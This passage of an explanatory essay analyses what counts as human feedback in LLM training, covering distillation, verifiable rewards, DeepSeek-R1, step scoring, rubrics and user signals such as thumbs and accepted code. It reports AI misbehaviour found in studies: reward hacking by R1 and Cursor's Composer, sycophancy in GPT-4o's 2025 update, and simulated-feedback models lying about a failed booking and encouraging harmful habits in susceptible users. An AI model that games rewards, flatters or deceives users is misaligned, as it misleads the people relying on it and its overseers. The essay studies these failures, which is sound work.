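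The expression in the large brackets is the RLHF objective, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model the teacher started from. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the student, so moving the student towards the teacher maximises the same objective that trained the teacher, with the teacher's probabilities replacing the reward model. Real teachers are not ideal, and many learned more from checkable answers than from people. Students of those teachers also learn mostly from checkable answers.

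### Preference pairs with no judge

A developer can also get preference labels from two models without asking anyone to compare their answers. In "delta learning", which the Allen Institute for AI used for its Olmo 3 models, a strong model and a weak one answer the same prompt, and the strong model's answer counts as preferred. The method assumes that a model can usually learn to give better answers from the difference between the two, even if neither is very good.

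As in SPIN, a rule assigns the labels, here by always preferring the strong model's answer to the weak model's. If the weak model answers correctly and the strong one makes a mistake, the pair trains the model to prefer the wrong answer.

Human feedback may still have shaped the strong model, but less of it can reach the student through DPO than through imitation, because DPO mainly teaches the student how the strong model's answers differ from the weak model's. If labellers who liked short answers had influenced both models equally, both answers would be short, and the pair would contain little information about length. A student that imitated the strong model's answers would still pick up the short style.

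### Is human feedback inherited?

One could argue that all these methods use human feedback indirectly, because many AI judges and teacher models were themselves trained with RLHF. If labellers' preferences still count as human feedback after passing through a reward model, it seems arbitrary to stop counting them after they pass through a judge or a teacher.

The argument does not apply when the labelling model was never trained with RLHF. Lee and colleagues used a labeller that had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues usually took their harmlessness labels from a pretrained model.

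The argument would also classify too many models as trained on human feedback. If all human writing counts, every language model qualifies. Counting only human judgements of model outputs hardly narrows the category, because the web now contains a lot of text by chatbots trained with RLHF, and a base model trained on recent web text is therefore indirectly shaped by labellers' rankings.

The number of links in the chain does not set a clear limit on what counts as human feedback either, because agreement with people can fall gradually. Suppose each model agrees with the judge it learned from on 80% of pairs and makes its errors independently. The first model agrees with people on 80% of pairs, the second on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ and the third on about 61%. Each further link brings agreement closer to the 50% expected by chance.

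A better approach is to ask what would happen if the people had judged differently, while holding the rest of the recipe fixed, including the web text. Otherwise every model would pass again, because reversing the 2022 InstructGPT rankings might have changed ChatGPT, and with it all the ChatGPT output that people later posted on the web.

Human labels affect a policy if different judgements would have changed it. Replacing the judges does not test this, because the new judges may make similar judgements. Lee and colleagues replaced people with a model and got summaries that raters liked equally well, but this does not show that the human labels had no effect on the RLHF policy. If those people had preferred rambling summaries, the RLHF reward model would have rewarded rambling.

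Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a teacher's demonstrations would pass it too. If labellers had taught the teacher to be brief, a student fine-tuned on its answers would also be brief. The student would inherit behaviour that feedback produced, but nothing in its own training evaluates a response. Similarly, if a labeller learned to write from an editor's comments, the editor's judgements influence every demonstration the labeller writes, but those demonstrations are still not feedback on the model.

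Human judgements from an earlier stage therefore count as human feedback in a training step if something in that step evaluates responses and its evaluations would have changed to match had people judged outputs differently. A reward model fitted to human labels meets both conditions. An RLHF-trained teacher that scores a student's own tokens also meets them, to the extent that human labels shaped the teacher. The table applies these conditions to the cases above.

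| Method | What evaluates the responses | Would it follow a change in people's judgements? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, helpfulness | reward model fitted to human labels | yes | RLHF, narrow sense |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness | reward model fitted to AI labels | no, it follows the principles and the judge | RLAIF |
| AI labels corrected with a human sample | model, adjusted towards people | yes, through the correction | RLHF, with AI labels filling in |
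| Annotator who pastes a chatbot's verdict | chatbot | no | AI feedback, whatever its name |
| Annotator helped by an AI critic | person | yes, if the person can and does overrule the critic | human feedback |
| SFT on the answers of an RLHF-trained teacher | nothing | does not arise | neither sense; inherited behaviour |
| On-policy distillation from an RLHF-trained teacher | the teacher's probabilities | yes, as far as human labels shaped the teacher | RLHF, broad sense |
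| Strong model's answer preferred to a weak one's | a fixed rule | no | neither sense |

AI judges that have been through RLHF are the least settled case, because they learned from people's verdicts but may be asked a different question. A judge trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then asked that same question, works as a reward model. If people taught the judge to be helpful and a developer asks it which answer is less harmful, their labels may have affected how well it reads and reasons, but nobody knows how far its verdicts would follow theirs. Finding out would mean retraining the judge on different labels and seeing whether its verdicts change. Until a developer does that, "AI feedback" is the more accurate name.

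## Criteria written in advance: answer keys, tests and rubrics

People can also shape training by setting a standard before the model has produced anything. They may write the answer to a mathematics problem, the tests that a piece of code must pass, or a list of points that a medical answer should cover. During training, a program or another model checks each response against that standard. The standard is human input, but it is less clearly human feedback, because nobody has to read a response.

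### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy writes several answers to the same question. A program compares each final answer with a key, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, turns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of a group of $G$ answers into:

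$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers match the key. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. A key is therefore useful only for questions that the policy sometimes, but not always, answers correctly.

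In the best-known example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning in the required format. Programs scored about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, with 512 answers per step. Neither people nor a model trained on people's preferences judged any of them. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

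DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. This limited the tasks it could use. For example, it left proofs out of its mathematics data because their correctness is hard to determine.

People did not write all the tests either. For thousands of competition problems whose original tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek removed invalid tests by checking them against submissions known to be correct, then kept the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

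### Human judgements in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the full R1 in four stages.

| Stage | What R1 learned from | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | thousands of reasoning examples, based on R1-Zero's correct answers | rewrote some examples in a conversational style and checked a model's rewrites of others |
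| First reinforcement learning | answer keys, tests and a reward for using one language | wrote the language rule |
| Second fine-tuning | about 600,000 reasoning examples with correct answers and 200,000 other examples | checked reasoning that a model had added to some of the other examples |
| Second reinforcement learning | the same kinds of rule, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | wrote the safety guidelines |

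DeepSeek describes the last stage as aligning the model with human preferences, but the preference labels for helpfulness came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It compared the two responses in each pair four times, with their order randomised. DeepSeek averaged the results and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference, so this part of the reward was RLAIF. The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Training against it was RLHF in the narrow sense if people marked the responses, or RLAIF if a model did.

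The last stage had a large effect on chat benchmarks. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. AlpacaEval also relies on a language model as its judge, so its scores are little direct evidence of what people prefer. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps because longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without doing what people wanted. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

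The clearest human judgements of outputs in R1's training came in the fine-tuning stages, where annotators checked rewritten reasoning that a model had produced. If they rejected the poor examples, this was filtered fine-tuning with human feedback, and so RLHF in the broad sense. These checks were a small part of the training, and most of the signal came from answer keys and tests.

### Is an answer key feedback?

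The person who writes an answer key does not judge the model's output, so by the object question a key is not feedback. Many keys come from exams written for students, and a correct key would be the same whatever the model answered. A key does affect training, since a wrong entry would reward wrong answers, but so does a demonstration, which is not feedback either.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) groups answer keys, tests and preference labels together as "per-instance human supervision", because each new task needs its own. That grouping suits the paper's question, which is how much work people must keep doing as training grows. But a key can score any number of answers to its question and contains no information about how the model behaves, whereas a preference label records what a person thought of two particular responses.

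A stronger objection is that developers rewrite their graders after reading the model's failures. For example, after seeing R1-Zero mix languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable output.

The objection is right about the language reward. People judged the outputs of a predecessor, R1-Zero, and if they had thought its language mixing harmless, DeepSeek would have had no reason to add the rule. The language reward is therefore a weak form of RLHF in the broad sense. It conveys only one general judgement about R1-Zero's writing, which a program then applies to answers nobody has read. The objection does not apply to the accuracy reward, because the answer keys did not depend on anyone's opinion of R1-Zero.

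Some revisions of a grader don't add a judgement like this. If a developer reads the outputs and finds that good answers are failing because the key lists 15 instead of 14, the corrected key contains only a fact about the problem. But suppose a coding model passes its tests by storing the expected results instead of solving the task. The developer reads ten such programs, decides that they should fail, and adds tests that catch them. Those tests contain the developer's verdict on the programs. If the developer does this every week for a year, the grader becomes something like a reward model fitted by hand.

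### Scoring each step: people or a program

A key scores only the final answer, so a policy can earn full reward for a correct answer with faulty reasoning. A process reward model instead scores each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on people's judgements. One of their problems describes a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator $x$. A labeller would mark the step "$5x = 2(3x - 7)$" positive. If the next step were "$5x = 6x - 7$", the labeller would mark it negative and could stop there, because the researchers used labels only up to the first mistake.

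The dataset contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. One model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. For labelling, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current reward model rated highly, since these were sure to expose an error in the reward model. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct, so three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.41.

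Selecting the solution that the process reward model scored highest, out of many, solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On a separate set of recent exam questions, this method was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when using a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, so this comparison alone does not show how much the step labels helped. Scoring steps also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data, where the large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

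The step labels were human feedback, but Lightman and colleagues used the resulting reward model only for best-of-$n$ sampling, so their method was not RLHF in either sense. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model would have been RLHF in the narrow sense.

Later the same year, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a program. The program has a language model finish a partial solution several times, then checks how many of the final answers match the key. The key for the fraction problem is 14, so if 6 of 8 continuations from a step reach 14, the step's estimated value is 0.75. The researchers mostly used a simpler version, which labels a step good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer.

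Apart from the optional neutral label in the human data, both methods train the reward model in the same way. If $y_i$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability that step $i$ is good, training minimises:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

A person marks whether a step is correct, whereas the program estimates whether the model can still reach the right answer from there. If a model recovers from a particular mistake 10% of the time, at least one of 4 continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 16 will succeed 81% of the time. In those cases, the simpler rule would label the mistake as good. *Math-Shepherd* reports this problem in a comparison with 160 hand-labelled steps, where the program's labels were 86% accurate with 4 continuations and less accurate with more.

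The program labelled about 440,000 solutions. PPO with the resulting reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on school-level problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. PPO with a reward model for final answers raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. No person judged a solution used for training, so this was not RLHF in either sense, even though it used PPO and a learned reward model.

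*Math-Shepherd* also found that its automatic labels trained a better reward model for MATH than Lightman and colleagues' human labels. This doesn't show that a program labels steps better than people do, because the automatic dataset was four times as large and covered solutions by models like the ones in the test, whereas people had labelled solutions from a GPT-4 model.

R1-Zero has since surpassed these results, scoring 95.9% on the same 500 MATH problems without any step labels, although it started from a newer base model. DeepSeek also tried process reward models for R1 and gave them up. It had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning and telling whether a step was correct, and it reported that a learned scorer inevitably led to reward hacking.

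Researchers are still studying step scoring in 2026, but people now do less of the labelling. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation, sampled continuations and automated judges as the usual sources of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) adds another source, the proof checker Lean. Yang and colleagues report that automatic labels can still be worse than those from people or language-model judges.

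People often check a sample of the labels instead. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps, and the researchers labelled 50 attempts themselves and agreed with the model 84% of the time. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), the researchers inspected 450 automatic labels and corrected 46. They used the corrected labels only to test their reward model, so these human judgements never entered training.

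Researchers also try to keep the reliability of checkable answers when scoring reasoning steps and proofs. *VeriGate* (2026) combines step scores with a check of the final answer, which is harder to exploit but gives no information about individual steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check the steps themselves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to find flaws in proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. DeepSeek later improved this verifier using automatically labelled proofs, without further human annotation, and the finished system reached gold-medal scores on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

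### From a rubric to a reward

Many tasks have no single right answer to put in a key. A rubric covers such tasks with a list of criteria, each of which a judge can check separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model as the judge and computed the reward as:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. An answer key is the special case with one criterion.

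One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the paper's weights to two invented responses. Response A does the calculation and recommends the full 780, while response B recommends 150 and explains why but leaves out the calculation.

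| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation before adjusting the dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Identifies severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | yes |
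| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 | 3.6/5.3 = 0.68 |

The safer answer receives the higher reward. With equal weights, the scores would be 3/7 and 5/7, so the ranking would not change. Weights also mattered little in the experiments. A policy trained without them scored 38.8% on a medical benchmark, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them.

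In another version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, and the researchers used it to compare rubrics written by different authors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
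|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics therefore worked about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had a good answer to work from. GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and the test, so some of the gain may come from fitting that judge's biases. Rubrics also helped on multiple-choice science questions, where those biases matter much less, but the relative improvement over a judge without rubrics was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

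Later studies disagree about how well models write criteria. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics for agent safety on 200 tasks and found that human-revised versions were generally stricter than the models' own. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that model-written criteria can look sensible without reflecting the facts and likely errors of a particular task. In *Writer-R1* (2026), however, criteria from a small trained model matched or beat human-curated ones at guiding revisions of creative writing. Guiding a revision is an easier test than serving as a reward, because the policy cannot learn to exploit the criteria.

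Expert-written criteria can also train a policy, although the evidence is modest. In *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same prompts, which probably inflates the gain. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining checkable answers with rubrics did better than using either alone.

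When an expert writes a rubric for a question and a language model uses it to grade answers, the training uses AI feedback guided by human criteria, because only the language model evaluates the answers. The classification changes if the rubric summarises earlier human judgements. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates candidate rubrics from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and keeps those that help a judge reproduce the original preference. If people supplied the preferences, the rubric carries their judgements into the reward much as a reward model would.

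### Written policies for safety

A safety policy covers every prompt, unlike a rubric, which usually applies to only one. OpenAI has trained models on written policies in two ways. In its rule-based rewards, a language model checks responses against short rules, and the results become part of the reward. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering.

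*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) groups deliberative alignment with Constitutional AI because both apply a fixed set of principles to all inputs. It describes rule-based rewards as "direct RLHF rewards", which could mislead readers into thinking that people judged the responses. A model does this by applying rules that people may have written.

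| Signal | What scores new outputs | Did people judge outputs? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or tests | program | no | neither sense |
| R1's language reward | program | yes, R1-Zero's | RLHF, broad sense, weakly |
| Human step labels, used only to select solutions | reward model | yes | human feedback, but not RLHF |
| Human step labels, used for reinforcement learning | reward model | yes | RLHF, narrow sense |
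| Step labels from sampled continuations | reward model | no | neither sense |
| Rubric written in advance | language model | no | AI feedback |
| Rubric derived from human preferences | language model | yes | RLHF, broad sense |
| Written safety policy | language model | depends on how people wrote it | AI feedback, sometimes with human feedback behind the rules |

How to classify the last row depends on the policy's history. A rule against lecturing users could come from general principles or from reading responses in which a model lectured them, as when Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their constitution. The wording could be the same either way, so readers cannot tell from a published policy alone whether human feedback influenced it.

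## Signals from users: thumbs, edits and behaviour

Users react to a model's responses without pay or instructions. Some press a thumbs-up button, some rephrase their question, and some never come back. Developers can turn any of these reactions into a reward. The user has seen the output, unlike the author of an answer key, but may not have meant to judge it.

### What each signal assumes

Metz and colleagues distinguish explicit feedback, which a person gives deliberately, from implicit feedback, which a developer must infer from less direct evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues count implicit feedback within RLHF and describe it as a side effect of actions taken for another purpose. For example, a programmer accepts a suggested line of code to finish the program, not to teach the model.

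Researchers apply the labels "implicit" and "explicit" inconsistently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls heart reactions "implicit signals", although a user has to hold down a message and choose the heart. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) treats purchases as "explicit behavioral feedback", although people buy things because they want them, not to give feedback. It is more informative to ask what a developer must assume to read each signal as approval.

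| Signal | Does the person mean to judge? | What a developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | yes, and unprompted | people who click want the same things as people who don't |
| Choice between two responses | yes, but only because the product asked | the user read both and did not click at random to carry on |
| Rewritten request | partly | the response was at fault, not the original wording, and users who don't rewrite are satisfied |
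| Accepted code suggestion | no, they mean to use it | the user checked the code and kept it |
| Continued use | no | the response made them stay, not habit or an unsolved problem |

Thumbs are the most deliberate of these signals, but even they can mislead. Metz and colleagues point out that optional thumbs tend to come from people with very positive or very negative reactions. Suppose 80% of 10,000 users like a response, but only 1% of satisfied users click, compared with 5% of dissatisfied ones. The response then gets 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, even though most users like it.

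### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues wanted to train on users' reactions because paid annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what users want. Users of the Meta AI chatbot give a heart, or "Love" reaction, to about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers collected a million responses, labelled those with a heart 1 and the rest 0, and oversampled the ones with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the label. This labelling treats every response without a heart as a negative example, even if the user was happy with it.

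The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses and they trained on the best one, with a KL penalty. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
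|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the policy learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

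The reward model predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts in live tests across ten earlier models. But hearts mostly reflected a cheerful tone, and the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. However, the 28% gain was only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. Even if hearts caused people to stay, this increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

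Another team at Meta relied less on user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user replied within ten minutes, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only the predictions of replies and thumbs-up, and only to help select examples for rejection sampling. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked responses by how engaging they were.

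Engagement was still the goal, so the annotators' explicit judgements were a proxy for users' behaviour. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. The proxy failed for the other version. Reward models scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, yet one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

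### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest account of the cause. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping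 the model from flattering users. It also said that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which likely amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI therefore named thumbs as a probable contributor rather than the sole cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A news summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, went further and reported that OpenAI attributed the problem specifically to overtraining on thumbs. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the thumbs reward and keeps the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed.

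Adding a new reward can change a model's behaviour even if nothing is wrong with the old one. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.2 higher overall, but changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not disclose its weights.

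User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the measures in such tests. If users approve of flattery, rewards and release tests based on their approval will both favour it. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation that could have provided an independent check.

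### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor trains its code-completion model, Tab, on what programmers do with its suggestions. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the prediction by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

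$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor sets the penalty for suggestions that users reject. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor applies these rewards with a policy gradient, which needs samples from the current model. It therefore releases a new checkpoint to users, collects their reactions and trains again, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short cycle can produce a lot of data. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore stayed about the same ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$ times the previous number), and most of the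 improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

This method has no reward model, so it is RLHF only in the broad sense, and only if accepting a suggestion counts as judging it.

Whether a recorded acceptance or rejection reflects the programmer's judgement depends partly on details of the software. In an open imitation of Cursor's method, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the software records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit first. It can therefore record a rejection when the programmer has only stopped to answer the phone. An acceptance can also mislead, because someone may accept a flawed suggestion that is quicker to fix than to type from scratch.

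Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays in the codebase is better evidence than a key press, because the programmer has had time to find out whether the code works.

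Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success. Trying scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Composer stopped when Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

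Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real than in simulated tests. Yet Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The reward Cursor had derived from users' reactions was encouraging the questions.

Purchases are another outcome to train on. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* reports that using them as a reward improved a shopping agent's recommendations. The researchers also converted complaints and corrections made during the conversation into token-by-token training signals, which made the agent better at dealing with users' concerns. The two kinds of signal complemented each other, which makes sense because a purchase shows that the shopper found something but not what was wrong with the earlier suggestions.

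### Models that target susceptible users

A model that learns from users can also learn which users are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on simulated thumbs ratings. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. They trained the model with KTO on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process.

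Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the failed attempt, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they approved of encouragement to do harmful things. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose each approved response gets a reward of 1, the 2% approve only of encouragement, and the rest approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98 and encouraging everyone averages 0.02, but a model that can tell the groups apart can average 1 by giving each group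 what it approves of. A smaller susceptible group would reduce the gain from targeting it, but targeting would still produce the highest average reward.

Mixing in existing safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about success but then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, partly because they did not include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

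Simulated users judged the responses in these experiments, so the feedback was AI feedback, and the researchers designed those users to reward bad behaviour. The results show what training can do if such users exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues also explain that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A user's own messages give the model much more information about the person judging it.

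Later evidence from real users supports part of this concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for potentially disempowering conversations, which could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions they would regret. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the model validated what the user already believed. Users tended to seek this validation and build on it. They also gave potentially disempowering conversations favourable thumbs ratings.

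That makes it more plausible that real users' approval can reward harmful responses. But the study observed conversations and did not train a model on the ratings, so it does not show that a deployed model has learned to target susceptible people. The strongest evidence of targeting still comes from simulation.

### Opinions and consequences

Nie and colleagues prefer annotators' labels because a developer can control their quality and composition. A trained labeller reads both responses and follows known instructions, whereas a user may click for any reason or not at all. On this view, a user's behaviour is weaker evidence of judgement than a labeller's choice.

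Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to relying on the labeller's judgement. They call it "human prejudgement" because the expert approves or rejects an action without seeing its consequences. A model trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as a student's exam results or a measurement of a new material's strength. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by rating a cake recipe after baking and eating the cake, when they know more about the recipe than an expert who has only read it.

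*Position* (2026) makes the related argument that a deployed agent will indefinitely perform worse than it could if it largely ignores its reward signals and waits for people to decide when to update it.

The argument for learning from consequences is sound, but it supports some user signals much more than others. A user who gives a recipe a thumbs-up seconds after reading it is also prejudging it, with less training than the expert. Silver and Sutton blur this difference by listing "likes" among grounded signals. A like is a real event, but it shows that the advice pleased someone, not that it worked. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which fits this distinction.

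Consequences also have drawbacks as a training signal. They arrive late and have many causes, so a headache may go away whatever the model recommended. They may also be the wrong things to optimise. Silver and Sutton list profit and sales, but a shopping agent could increase both by selling people things they don't need. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' satisfaction adjust how the reward function selects and combines the measurements. Human judgement would then determine the objective again, and the model would again have an incentive to influence the people doing the judging.

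Whether labellers or users give better evidence depends on what each can see. A labeller with access to the tool's log would notice a failed booking that the user would miss. But InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what customers wanted, while a programmer who keeps an edit for a month knows what the code was for and whether it worked.

A user's reaction counts as human feedback, at least weakly, if the user was responding to a particular output and would have acted differently had they thought it worse. Accepting a suggested line of code usually counts, but returning to an app the next day mostly does not, because it reflects the whole product and the user's habits.

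| Training signal | What the person evaluates | Route | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions at Meta | a response | reward model, then training on the best of four samples | RLHF, broad sense, close to narrow |
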